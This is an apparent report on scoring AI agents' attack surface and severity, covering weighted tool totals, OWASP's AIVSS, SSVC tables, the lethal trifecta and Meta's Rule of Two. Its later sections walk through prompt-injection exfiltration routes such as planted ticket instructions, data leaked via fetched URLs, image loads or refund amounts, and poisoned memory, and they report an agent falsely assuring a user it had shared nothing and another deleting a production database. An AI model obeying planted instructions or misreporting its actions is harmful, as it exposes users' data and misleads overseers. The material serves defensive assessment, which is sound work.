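The coding agent comes last in every row, as it did in the count of tools, although it could do the most damage of the three. It scores w and the support agent scores 5 + 3w, so no choice of weights corrects the ranking as long as the shell counts as one tool in the same class as a refund. Testing a range of weights, as Manadhata and colleagues did, would make this ranking look reliable. The fault is in using the tool as the unit, because an analyst can list a program's entry points from its source code but no such list exists for a shell.

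An assessor could list what the shell can do and score each item. Suppose the items are reading files (1), editing files that have saved versions (3), deleting other files (5), installing software (5), sending data to any address (5) and using a cloud key left on the machine (5). The coding agent then scores 24 and comes first under the original weights. But the cloud key may authorise ten separate irreversible operations, and listing each of them would raise the score to 69 without any change in what the agent can do. As with a plain count, the total mostly reflects how finely the assessor divides the shell's abilities. If an assessor has to include general-purpose tools in a total, every agent in the comparison needs the same unit, such as one entry for each kind of effect on each system. It is usually clearer to score the narrow tools and describe the shell separately.

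### Versions made for agents

Several papers from 2026 adapt weighted totals to agents and try to fix different parts of the problem. *Recursive Governance* (2026) addresses agents like the reporting agent, whose many harmless tools add up to a high score. Its weights are 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading from an outside service, 2.5 for a reversible write and 5 for an irreversible one. The paper describes a simple risk score that adds these weights to the product of the agent's impact and autonomy. In its example, such a score could wrongly put a read-only indexing agent with dozens of endpoints in the highest risk tier.

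On these weights, the support agent scores 18.5, the reporting agent 10 and the coding agent 5. Lowering the weight for reading breaks the tie, but a reporting agent with forty tools would still score 20, more than the support agent. The paper therefore replaces the open-ended sum with a bounded formula that separates the breadth of an agent's tools from their severity. This formula avoids overrating a harmless agent with many tools, but whether it rates a powerful agent with one tool correctly still depends on the value the assessor enters for the shell.

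Recording only the most severe action also keeps large numbers of harmless tools from dominating. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent's run by the worst action the agent took, except when the agent escalates its access. Applied to the tools an agent has, the same rule gives the support agent 5, the reporting agent 1 and the coding agent 5. This correctly ranks the reporting agent lowest, but it can't separate the other two, and the support agent's score wouldn't change if that agent gained ten more irreversible tools.

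*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) measures the attack surface at each step of a task by counting the medium- and high-risk tools the agent can see. It also reports a weighted version, because a count treats a tool that transfers funds the same as one that updates a calendar event. If the support agent could see only the three tools it needs to answer a parcel question, its weighted score on the first set of weights would be 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 instead of 20.

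A developer can easily lower a per-step score by hiding tools the agent needs, and an agent with no visible tools would score zero. To guard against this, the paper also measures the share of steps at which the next tool the task requires is visible, and the share of tasks needing authorisation that fail because the agent never saw a tool it was entitled to use. Any weighted score that a developer is trying to lower needs to be paired with measures like these.

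#### The OpenClaw formula

The most elaborate formula comes from Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*. OpenClaw is a system that people run on their own machines, in which one or more agents can carry out shell commands, operate a browser and install add-ons. Jamshidi and colleagues divide it into exposures, such as a network port or the interface through which it installs add-ons, and define the attack surface as

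A = Σ P × I × γ × λ

For each exposure, P is the share of trial attacks that succeed. I is the fraction of the system's resources, credentials and other objects that a successful attack reaches. γ is the ratio of the agent's privilege after the attack to its privilege before, and λ is how long the exposure stays unfixed. Each factor is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a system with n exposures has a total of at most n.

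I improves on fixed weights because it depends on what an attack can reach, not on the type of tool. A shell in a sealed container and a shell with a cloud key would get different values. The other factors cause difficulties. P, for example, depends on the model as much as on the permissions. In Jamshidi and colleagues' trials, prompt injection succeeded 37 percent of the time with GPT-5.2 and 31 percent with DeepSeek-R1, so changing the model would change a system's score even if its permissions stayed the same. An assessor interested in possible damage can set P to 1 and use the rest of the formula.

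Persistence makes sense as a factor for a slow data leak, which grows while the exposure is open. It can mislead for deletion, because an exposure open for a tenth as long scores a tenth as much. The agent in the account that Jarmak retells took nine seconds to delete a production database. The privilege ratio is greater than 1 whenever an attack gains any privilege, so the total depends on the largest ratio the assessor allows for when rescaling.

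Jamshidi and colleagues also give a rule for systems of several agents that act if any one agent proposes an action. The combined attack surface is 1 minus the product of (1 − A) over all the agents. This is the standard rule for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. It works only if A is no more than 1, but under their definition A can be as high as the number of exposures. For example, two agents with an attack surface of 2 each would have a combined attack surface of 1 − (−1 × −1) = 0. Anyone using the rule has to rescale A first, perhaps by dividing it by the number of exposures.

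Their results tables do not give the total itself. They give its entropy, a measure of how evenly the risk is spread over the exposures:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is one exposure's share of the total. Entropy was 0.42 in ordinary use, 0.71 under prompt injection and 0.55 under prompt injection with defences in place. Jamshidi and colleagues read a low value as a sign that fixing a few dominant exposures would help, and a high one as a reason for several layers of defence.

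That is a sensible use, but entropy does not measure the amount of risk. Suppose three exposures contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The total is 1 and the entropy, with natural logarithms, is 0.64. If a developer reduces the largest to 0.1, the total falls to 0.3 and the entropy rises to 1.10. The system is much safer despite its higher entropy, so a rise from 0.42 to 0.71 does not by itself show that the attack surface grew.

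Jamshidi and colleagues measure an agent's privilege with a different function. It adds a multiple of the number of credentials to a multiple of the logarithm of one plus the number of actions, so each further action adds less than the one before. They intend this to stop long tool lists from inflating the result. Of the three invented agents, the reporting agent scores 4.0, the support agent 2.9 and the coding agent 1.7 if each has one credential, both multipliers are 1 and every tool counts as one action. The logarithm narrows the gaps but keeps the same misleading order, because the function still counts actions without weighting them.

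### Unused tools, protective tools and similar systems

Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, warn that reducing an attack surface does not always improve security. Uninstalling security software makes the surface smaller but the computer less safe. Agents have protective tools too. If the shop gave the support agent a tool that saves a copy of a customer's record before each edit, the tool would add 3 to the agent's score, because it writes something that people can remove. Removing the tool would improve the score but make mistakes harder to repair. An assessor should give protective tools a weight of zero or list them separately.

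A second objection concerns tools that an agent has but never uses. Pendleton and colleagues describe a proposal to measure only the part of the attack surface that attackers have exercised, but point out that attackers may use a different part in future. A score based on an agent's logs has the same weakness. If the support agent hasn't called delete_customer in six months, the score would leave the tool out, yet a planted instruction could still trigger it. The lack of use is a good reason to remove the tool, but the score should include it for as long as the agent has it.

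Manadhata and colleagues meant their metric for comparing similar systems, such as two versions of one program or two programs that do the same job. Ranking a support agent against a coding agent goes beyond that purpose, which accounts for much of the trouble with the three scores. Comparing two versions of the support agent is closer to the intended use. If the shop changes delete_customer so that it hides a record for 30 days before erasing it, the tool's weight drops from 5 to 3 and the agent's score from 20 to 18. Both scores use the same units, and the score correctly falls when the tool becomes less dangerous.

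The score still changes only when a tool moves from one class to another. Limiting send_email to the customer who opened the ticket, or raising the refund limit to $2,000, leaves the score at 20, and neither change affects the counts of tools and scopes. Because the score adds up the tools one by one, it also misses any harm that takes two of them in sequence. One remedy for the first problem is to replace the fixed class weight with an estimate based on the tool's arguments. The weight for issue_refund could be the largest sum it can pay out in a day, and the weight for send_email could depend on how many people it can reach and what the agent can read. The developer then has to justify each figure, and changing a limit changes the score.

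## Scoring severity on the model of CVSS

Weighted totals rate a whole agent, but security teams more often score one weakness at a time to decide what to fix first. The standard scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and, according to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, dates from 2005. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, has adapted CVSS to AI agents.

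### What CVSS rates

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams, maintains CVSS. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) divides the metrics for a software flaw into four groups. Base metrics describe the flaw itself and stay the same wherever the software runs. Threat metrics record whether attackers are using the flaw. Environmental metrics adjust for one organisation's defences and how much it depends on the affected system. Supplemental metrics add context but don't change the score.

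There are eleven base metrics:

| Base metric | What the assessor decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to be | Network, adjacent, local, physical |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker has to get round security measures | Low, high |
| Attack requirements | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | None, present |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high |
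| User interaction | Whether someone other than the attacker has to take part | None, passive, active |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system (three metrics) | How badly the attack harms each | None, low, high |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of other systems (three metrics) | How badly the attack harms each | None, low, high |

The assessor writes the answers as a line of abbreviations called a vector. AV:N, for example, means that an attacker can strike over a network. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* explains that the scoring method sorts the answers into six sets, and that the combination of levels across the sets is called a MacroVector. Security experts judged how severe each MacroVector is, and a lookup table holds their scores. If a vector is milder than the worst case in its MacroVector, the calculator subtracts a little from the score. Scores of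 9.0 and above are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

The base score rates severity in a reasonable worst case, not risk. FIRST expects each organisation to add the threat and environmental metrics, and asks publishers to label a score that lacks them "CVSS-B". Many published scores lack them because the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, assesses only the base metrics. The security company Rapid7 (2023) points out that assessing the other metrics takes time that organisations might spend elsewhere.

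CVSS scores omit two things that matter for measuring an action space. FIRST places the number of customers affected and the money lost outside the scope of CVSS. Recovery, meaning how hard it is to restore a system and its data, is a supplemental metric, so it can't change the score. A flaw that lets an attacker erase a shop's customer records gets the same score whether the shop can restore them in ten minutes or never.

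### Permissions that work as designed

CVSS rates flaws, and a permission that works as designed isn't a flaw. OWASP describes a scenario in which an agent is told to clear a cache and misreads this as an order to delete the root directory, which contains every file on the machine. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it. If no attacker caused the mistake, the questions about the attacker's distance, privileges and effort can't be answered. The same is true when the support agent accidentally emails one customer's address to another.

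An assessor who wants a score anyway has to name a flaw, and several of OWASP's examples use prompt injection. But every agent that follows instructions in untrusted text has much the same flaw, so their scores have to differ mostly on the impact metrics, each of which has only three levels. A shop's agent that could leak 10,000 customer records and one that could leak ten million might both rate High for confidentiality.

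### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS version 4.0 base score and adjusts it for the kind of agent that has the flaw. In OWASP's example, a database flaw in a passive reporting tool is dangerous, but the same flaw is worse in an agent that can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor.

The assessor rates the agent on ten factors. Each gets 0.0 if the characteristic is absent, 0.5 if it is partial or limited, and 1.0 if it is fully present. Adding the ratings gives a factor total, F, between 0 and 10. In version 0.5, which OWASP published in 2025, the score was the average of the base score and the factor total, multiplied by a threat multiplier T:

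AIVSS = (CVSS + F) / 2 × T

Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current formula on 19 March 2026. OWASP does not appear to have published a later version by early October. Version 0.8 treats the base score as a starting point and fills part of the gap between it and 10:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

T is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated it, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. M is a mitigation factor of 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones. T defaults to 0.97 and M to 1.00. Version 0.8 also replaced goal-driven planning, one of the ten factors, with reliance on natural language.

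Under the old formula, a severe flaw's score could be lowered if the agent had few risky characteristics, but under the new one only the mitigation factor can take a score below the CVSS base.

### Scoring the support agent's send_email tool

Suppose an attacker sends the shop a ticket with hidden instructions to look up customers and email their records to the attacker's address. The flaw is that the agent obeys instructions in tickets. The attacker works over the internet (attack vector: network), has no defences to bypass (complexity: low), needs no special conditions (requirements: none), needs no login (privileges: none) and needs nobody else's help (user interaction: none). The agent can read every customer's record, so the loss of confidentiality is high. Sending an email neither alters the records nor makes them unavailable, so the integrity and availability impacts on the vulnerable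 system are none.

CVSS version 4.0 gives the vector as it stands a base score of 8.7, assuming that the attack harms no other system. An assessor who had found the warehouse inbox that triggers shipments would have to record harm to other systems too.

Two assessors now rate the agent on the ten factors. They know that the agent acts without approval, keeps partial logs and stores a conversation only until the ticket closes.

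| Factor | What earns 0.0 | What earns 1.0 | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person always approves | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tools | Read-only tools or none | Broad tools with high authority | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Language | Accepts only structured input | Plain text directly drives tool calls | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
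| Non-determinism | Follows fixed rules | High variance and weak safeguards | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Opacity | Full record of its decisions | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on different roles while running | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | 0.0 | 0.0 |
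| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can alter its tools or run code it writes | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total (F) | | | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The assessors disagree about how to rate the agent's tools and whether the shop's safeguards keep its behaviour within bounds. Assessor A gives the tools 0.5, OWASP's rating for a mixture of read and write tools with tight limits, because refunds are capped at $200 each. Assessor B gives them 1.0 because the agent can send emails to any address.

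Using the default multipliers, A's score is 8.7 + 1.3 × 0.45 × 0.97 = 9.27, which rounds to 9.3, and B's is 8.7 + 1.3 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 9.39, which rounds to 9.4. Both are Critical. The disagreement has little effect on the score because the factors can add at most 1.3 points to a base score of 8.7. With a base score of 2.1, the same disagreement would change the result by almost 0.8.

Judgements about defences matter much more. Suppose the shop filters tickets for suspicious instructions. The score falls from 9.3 to 7.7 if A considers the filter a partial mitigation, and to 6.2, which is Medium, if A considers it a strong one. OWASP calls the lowest multiplier, 0.67, provisional until organisations report how well their mitigations work.

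The score also changes little when the tools change. Under A's other ratings, changing the tools factor from read-only to broad, high-authority access would add only 0.13 points. The base score would also change, but not by much. If the assessor counts everything the injected agent could do, including deleting records, all three impacts on the shop's system become high. The base score is then 9.3, the figure OWASP gives the same vector in another example, and the final score is 9.6. Removing delete_customer would make a real difference to the shop, but if the assessor then returned to the email-only score, the final score would fall only from 9.6 to 9.3. OWASP advises treating such scores as equivalent because they are in the same band.

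### Weaknesses of the scores

The factor ratings are ordinal, so they rank the levels without measuring the distance between them. A 1.0 is worse than a 0.5, but nothing shows that it is twice as bad, or that full autonomy is as bad as full opacity. Adding the ratings assumes both. If all other factors are zero, an agent with six partial factors totals 3.0 and an agent with two full factors totals 2.0. If OWASP had set "partial" at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the levels would be in the same order, but the totals would be 1.8 and 2.0, and the second agent would rank as more severe.

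OWASP acknowledges part of this problem. It warns that the final scores are not interval data and tells assessors not to average them and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal. But it treats the gap between 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningful because the two scores fall in different bands, Medium and High. That boundary depends on the same arithmetic, and two assessors who differed on one factor could assign different bands.

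#### Disagreement between scorers

Rapid7 lists assessors' interpretations and biases among the reasons CVSS scores are subjective, but doesn't measure their effect. OWASP's two versions provide some indirect evidence about this effect in AIVSS, because they score the same ten risks with nearly the same scenarios.

| Risk | CVSS base | F in v0.5 | F in v0.8 | Score in v0.5 | Score in v0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
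| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 8.3, then 9.4 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
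| Supply chain | 9.3 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

The factor total rose for every risk. The largest change was for the supply chain, where an attacker plants malicious code in a software library that the agent loads. In 2025, OWASP's assessors reasoned that this was a traditional software attack that the agent's abilities barely amplified, and gave it a total of 1.0. In 2026, the total was 6.5. The replaced factor, which scored zero in both versions, did not contribute to the increase. Seven of the nine factors that the versions share went up.

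This is weaker evidence than a controlled study in which several people score the same agents independently. OWASP added a detailed rubric between the versions, and its assessors could have changed their minds. But the change shows how much room the ratings leave for judgement, even within the project that wrote them.

The base scores are also open to interpretation. FIRST defines user interaction as the involvement of a person other than the attacker. In its goal manipulation example, OWASP sets user interaction to "active" because the attacker has to converse with the agent. That conversation doesn't count under FIRST's definition, so if nobody else has to take part, the right value is "none", which raises the severity score.

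#### Scores near the top of the scale

Seven of the ten risks are Critical under version 0.8, and the lowest score is 7.1. Under version 0.5, the scores ran from 3.0 to 8.7 and none was Critical. Both the new formula and the higher ratings contributed to the increase. For goal manipulation, the new formula alone would have raised the score from 3.0 to 5.2, and the new ratings brought it to 7.1.

The formula sets a high floor for any agent with many risky characteristics. With a factor total of 7.5, the default threat multiplier and no mitigation, even a flaw with a base score close to zero would score about 7.3, which is High. Seven of OWASP's ten scenarios have a factor total of at least 7.5. The mitigation factor caps scores at 8.3 for partial mitigation, which rules out Critical, and at 6.7 for strong mitigation, which also rules out High. A team's view of its own defences may therefore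 decide the severity band before anyone examines the flaw.

#### Whether the scores track harm

OWASP surveyed its contributors in December 2025 about the relative severity of the ten risks, and presents the results as an external check on the scoring system. The contributors ranked access control violation highest, followed by critical systems interaction and goal manipulation. Critical systems interaction ranks seventh by score, and goal manipulation ranks last.

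The difference may come partly from the scenarios, since OWASP scored goal manipulation using an assistant that gives inaccurate answers, while contributors may have imagined something worse. The average rankings were also close together, which OWASP interprets as a sign that the risks are interdependent. Disagreement among the contributors would produce the same pattern, because opposing opinions cancel out in an average. The survey also recorded the opinions of people who had worked on the project, rather than actual damage.

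Testing a score against outcomes means checking whether higher-scoring agents or tools do more harm. Waghmare and Sufi came closer to this by comparing their reversibility check's verdicts with recorded attacks, though on only one model. OWASP's scores would need a similar comparison with incidents or test results before a company could rely on them to predict damage.

#### One flaw at a time

Each AIVSS score covers one flaw, and because OWASP advises against averaging scores, there is no obvious way to score a whole agent. The number of findings also depends on how the assessor divides them. The support agent's obedience to instructions in tickets could count as one flaw, or as one per tool that an attacker could misuse. CVSS can record harm that spreads to other systems, and OWASP tells assessors to include every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools. OWASP also recommends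 considering how agents, tools and workflows interact when reassessing a system. The formula has no term for those interactions, so the assessor has to find them and describe them in the vector.

### Triage and decision tables

The main argument for building on CVSS is that security teams already use it. Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* argues that AIVSS saves them from learning a new vocabulary when they are already struggling with long lists of software flaws. Lakera sells AI security products and members of its staff contributed to AIVSS, but the point is reasonable, because a team that tracks every other flaw on a scale of 0 to 10 can add agents to the same queue.

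The score can also help a team choose a remedy. If the base score is low and the final score high, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory rather than focusing on the technical flaw. To apply this advice, a team needs the base score as well as the final score. Version 0.5 attached the base score and factor total to every result, while version 0.8 makes recording them optional. An assessor should publish both, along with the mitigation factor and the reasons for it, so that readers can recalculate the score with their own ratings.

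However, when most items in a queue are rated Critical, the ratings don't show which to fix first. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision. The assessor answers a few questions and looks up the action to take in a table. The questions depend on the assessor's role. *SSVC.pm* (2026), a post introducing a software version of the method, explains that someone publishing a warning has different decisions to make from someone updating a fleet of servers.

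OWASP is working on an SSVC method for agents to use alongside its scores. An unfinished draft, CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, comes from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws. It asks three questions, each with three possible answers:

- Exploitation: whether there is no known exploit, a public demonstration or well-known method, or active use by attackers.
- Agentic impact level: whether the agent is a "copilot" that needs human oversight and can't execute code, a "specialist" with significant autonomy in one domain, or a "prime mover" with broad autonomy that can control other systems.
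- Systemic impact: whether the possible damage is contained, significant for a major business function, or critical to the whole organisation or to public safety.

Together the answers give 27 combinations, each with one of four outcomes: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle (sooner than the normal schedule) or immediate. Prompt injection is a well-known method, so these are the outcomes for an agent that is open to it but not yet under attack:

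| | Contained | Significant | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Specialist | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
| Prime mover | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |

The support agent is a specialist, and leaking 10,000 customer records would be at least significant, so the shop should deal with it out of cycle. The reporting agent is closest to a copilot with contained impact, so it is scheduled. If the coding agent can reach systems the company can't survive without, it calls for out-of-cycle action if it is a specialist and immediate action if it is a prime mover.

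The table avoids adding ordinal ratings, but assessors can still disagree. If two assessors give adjacent answers to one question and agree on the other two, the outcome differs in 29 of the 54 possible cases. They can at least locate the disagreement easily, because each answer is a short statement about the agent that they can check against evidence. The systemic question is the most useful for an action space, since CERT/CC defines it in terms of blast radius and it applies even when the software has no flaw. To answer it, the assessor still has to work out what the agent could reach and do, including by using several tools together.

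## Permissions that are harmless alone and dangerous together

A score that adds up an agent's tools, or rates its flaws one at a time, can miss harm that requires several tools. The invented support agent needs to read tickets, look up customers and send email, and a security reviewer could reasonably approve each of those permissions on its own. Together they let a stranger obtain any customer's record by writing to the shop.

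### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, a software developer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", names three abilities that an agent should not have at the same time:

- It can read private data.
- It takes in untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control.
- It can communicate outward in a way that could carry data to an attacker.

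The attacker uses prompt injection, planting an instruction in an email or web page that the agent will read. If the agent obeys, it uses its own credentials to look up the private data and send it out.

Removing any one ability stops this route. Without untrusted content, the attacker can't give the agent instructions. Without private data, there is nothing to steal, and without an outward channel, the data stays inside. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a five-element version of the condition and also concludes that breaking any one element prevents the leak. Other kinds of leak remain possible. For example, an agent that never reads untrusted content can still email a file to the wrong person by mistake.

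The support agent has all three abilities. It reads strangers' text through read_ticket, reads private data through get_customer, and sends data out through send_email. Limiting send_email to the customer who opened the ticket would prevent misdirected emails but not this theft, because the attacker opened the ticket. The shop would also have to limit get_customer to that customer's record.

The reporting agent reads private data but has no way to send it out. If a supplier hid an instruction in a product description, the agent might give a manager a false answer, but it couldn't send the staffing data to the supplier. This assumes that the manager's screen shows only text. If the screen automatically loads images from web addresses in the answer, the agent can put data into an address, and the screen will send it when it loads the image. The coding agent has all three abilities in one tool,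 its shell, which can read files, download pages and send data to any address the network allows.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to other kinds of harm. Its name comes from a 2019 rule for the Chromium web browser, which tells programmers not to combine untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's version, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

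- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with an empty context, Meta recommends supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

Property C is wider than Willison's outward channel because it includes changes inside the company's own systems. The two rules therefore disagree about some versions of the support agent:

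| Version of the support agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| All six tools | Present | Broken |
| Without send_email | Absent, if customers can't see what the other tools write | Broken, because the agent can still edit records, pay refunds and delete customers |
| Without send_email, and with a person approving every change | Absent | Satisfied, if the person reads each request |

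Removing send_email closes the obvious route for theft, but a planted instruction could still make the agent pay the attacker $200 repeatedly. Willison's trifecta doesn't cover this because no data leaves the shop, so an assessor who used only that test would pass an agent that a stranger could use to empty the refund account.

The Rule of Two also has a gap. Meta's diagram marks any two properties as safe, but in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) Willison objects that untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm without private data. For example, an agent that moderates a public forum reads strangers' posts and can delete them. One planted instruction could make it erase every discussion, even though everything on the forum is public. An assessor could classify the forum as a sensitive system, which would bring the agent under the rule. But if everything worth protecting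 counts as sensitive, almost any agent with property C also has property B, and the rule becomes a ban on combining untrusted input with the power to change things. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

### Separation of duties and other combinations

An employee who can both request and approve a payment can steal without help, so companies give the two powers to different people. This principle, called separation of duties, comes from accounting, and the US government's catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, includes it as control AC-5. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, describes it as forbidding any single party to both propose and approve a sensitive operation. The trifecta concerns an outsider who takes control of an agent, whereas separation of duties also limits what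 an agent can do through its own error.

| Combination | What it allows | One way to split it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing and approving the same change | A change that nobody else has reviewed | Keep the approval credential out of the agent's reach |
| Editing code and deploying it | Faulty or malicious code in the live system | Have another party release the exact version that a reviewer approved |
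| Writing to a store and later reading from it | An instruction that outlasts the session in which it arrived | Treat everything in the store as untrusted |

Splitting a job between two agents helps only if neither can finish it alone. *AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes replicating authority from separating it, and measures separation as the average number of parties needed to bring about each possible outcome. Suppose the support agent can bring about four outcomes (an edit, a refund, an email or a deletion) by itself, so the average is 1. Adding a second agent with the same tools leaves the average at 1. If the second agent instead has to confirm every refund, refunds need two parties and the average rises to 1.25.

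That number can overstate the protection. Jing cites an industry analysis warning that agents may approve their own requests by routing them through each other. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same ticket may also both follow the same planted instruction, so the second approval adds little. A check by a person, or by a fixed rule that never reads the ticket, is more independent.

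*L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents that applies separation of duties to code. One agent builds a program from source code but can't run it, and another runs the program but can't change it. A fingerprint of the file's contents identifies the exact version the second agent receives. Before the build, a separate step downloads the software components the project needs. That step has access only to public files, and the agents build and run the program without network access. A bad component could still get into the program, but the only step with a network connection has no private code to leak.

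Stored text is easier to overlook, because it may do no harm until an agent reads it weeks later. *ASTELD* (2026) notes that an attacker who misleads OpenClaw can make it alter its own memory files, so the malicious behaviour survives a restart. *AgentTrap* (2026), a test of add-on skills for agents, has a separate category for skills that write settings which later sessions will trust.

The support agent has such a store even though it keeps no memory between tickets. A malicious ticket could make the agent use update_customer to write an instruction into another customer's record. If that customer asks a question a month later, get_customer returns the instruction. Meta's advice to start a new session therefore works only if the new session doesn't read anything the old one wrote under an attacker's influence.

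### Checking a session for dangerous combinations

An assessor can look for these combinations with the inventory described earlier. The check has five steps.

1. List every tool in a running session, including tools the application adds itself. Include things it does automatically, such as loading memory files or displaying images.
2. Label each item with the properties it supplies: untrusted content, private data or sensitive systems, an outward channel, and changes to state. Also note which stores it reads and writes, and whether it can propose, approve or deploy a change.
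3. Take the union of the labels. If L(t) is the set of labels on item t, the session's label set is the union of L(t) over every t.
4. Flag the session if its label set contains a forbidden combination, such as untrusted content, private data and an outward channel.
5. For each flag, name the tool that supplies each property and the limit that would remove it. Repeat the check when a tool, a limit or the application changes.

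For the support agent, the labels might be:

| Tool | Untrusted content | Private data or sensitive system | Outward channel | Changes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | Yes | Yes, if customers include personal details | No | No |
| get_customer | Yes, if customers can edit part of the record | Yes | No | No |
| update_customer | No | Yes | Yes, if customers can see the record | Yes |
| issue_refund | No | Yes | Yes, through the amount | Yes |
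| send_email | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| delete_customer | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The union contains all four labels, and would even without send_email, because two other tools may carry data out. An attacker with a customer account could get the agent to copy someone else's address into the attacker's own record. The refund amount is a much narrower channel, but a refund of $73.21 can encode four digits of a phone number, and nothing limits the number of refunds. Whether these routes matter depends on how much the data is worth and whether anyone would notice.

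The union ignores the order of calls, so it can flag a session that is safe in practice. Meta allows an agent to browse the internet first and then switch permanently to internal data if the system disables outward communication at the switch. An assessor can label the two phases separately if the system enforces the order, rather than relying on an instruction to the agent not to browse afterwards.

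*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests a list of forbidden tool combinations on 544 data-stealing cases from InjecAgent, a set of prompt-injection tests. Each test starts with the attack already under way and checks whether the rules block the attacker's next tool, so the result doesn't depend on how the model responds. Without the rules, every theft succeeded. The full list stopped all of them, but leaving out one pair of tools let 39.9 percent through.

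### How labels go wrong

The most common trap is a tool that seems only to read but can also send data out. A tool that fetches web pages changes no records, so its publisher can mark it read-only, and an assessor might label it only as a source of untrusted content. But the address it requests can carry private data to whoever runs the website. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, which collects reports of such attacks, describes one from September 2025 in which hidden text in a PDF directed the Notion agent to put client data into a web search.

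Anthropic had anticipated this problem, so the web-fetching tool in its Claude chat assistant refused addresses the model had composed, but it allowed links found in pages it had already fetched. In a July 2026 test that Willison reports, a researcher built a site that led Claude through a series of links, one letter at a time. The researcher recovered the user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of requests. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

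An agent can reveal private information just by choosing which page to open. *AgentTell* (2026) tests browsing agents on tasks in which the page they open depends on something private about the user. In one session, Claude opened a website's guide for premium subscribers, and the website logged the request. Claude then told the user that it had not shared the name of their plan. Agents gave similar false assurances in 34.5 percent of the 4,663 sessions that leaked private information, so an assessor should rely on network logs rather than the agent's own account.

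An agent restricted to approved sites can still leak data through one of them. In January 2026, Willison described an attack on Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which could contact only approved sites. One was Anthropic's service, which accepts file uploads, so researchers had the agent upload the user's files to an account they controlled.

Untrusted content can also arrive through an internal system. Some companies automatically turn customer emails into tickets in the system their programmers use, so a coding agent that reads those tickets is reading text written by strangers. The assessor should therefore label content by who could have written it, not by where it is stored. Likewise, a tool has an outward channel if anyone outside the company can observe something the agent chooses, including which page it opens.

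### Documented cases and counts

Researchers have demonstrated data theft through the trifecta on many products. In May 2025, a team posted an issue (a public request or bug report) on a GitHub project. When the project's owner asked an agent to look at the issues, the agent published the names of the owner's private projects. GitHub's own MCP server supplied all three abilities. Other researchers described a database attack in which a customer's support ticket leads a programmer's agent to copy secret access tokens into the ticket, where the customer can read them. An attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot needed only an email, and it could send out the stolen data in the address of an image. Willison wrote in June 2025 that vendors had promptly fixed almost all the cases he had seen, usually by closing the channel that let data out. These attacks are mostly security researchers' demonstrations,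 so they don't show how often criminals have carried out such attacks.

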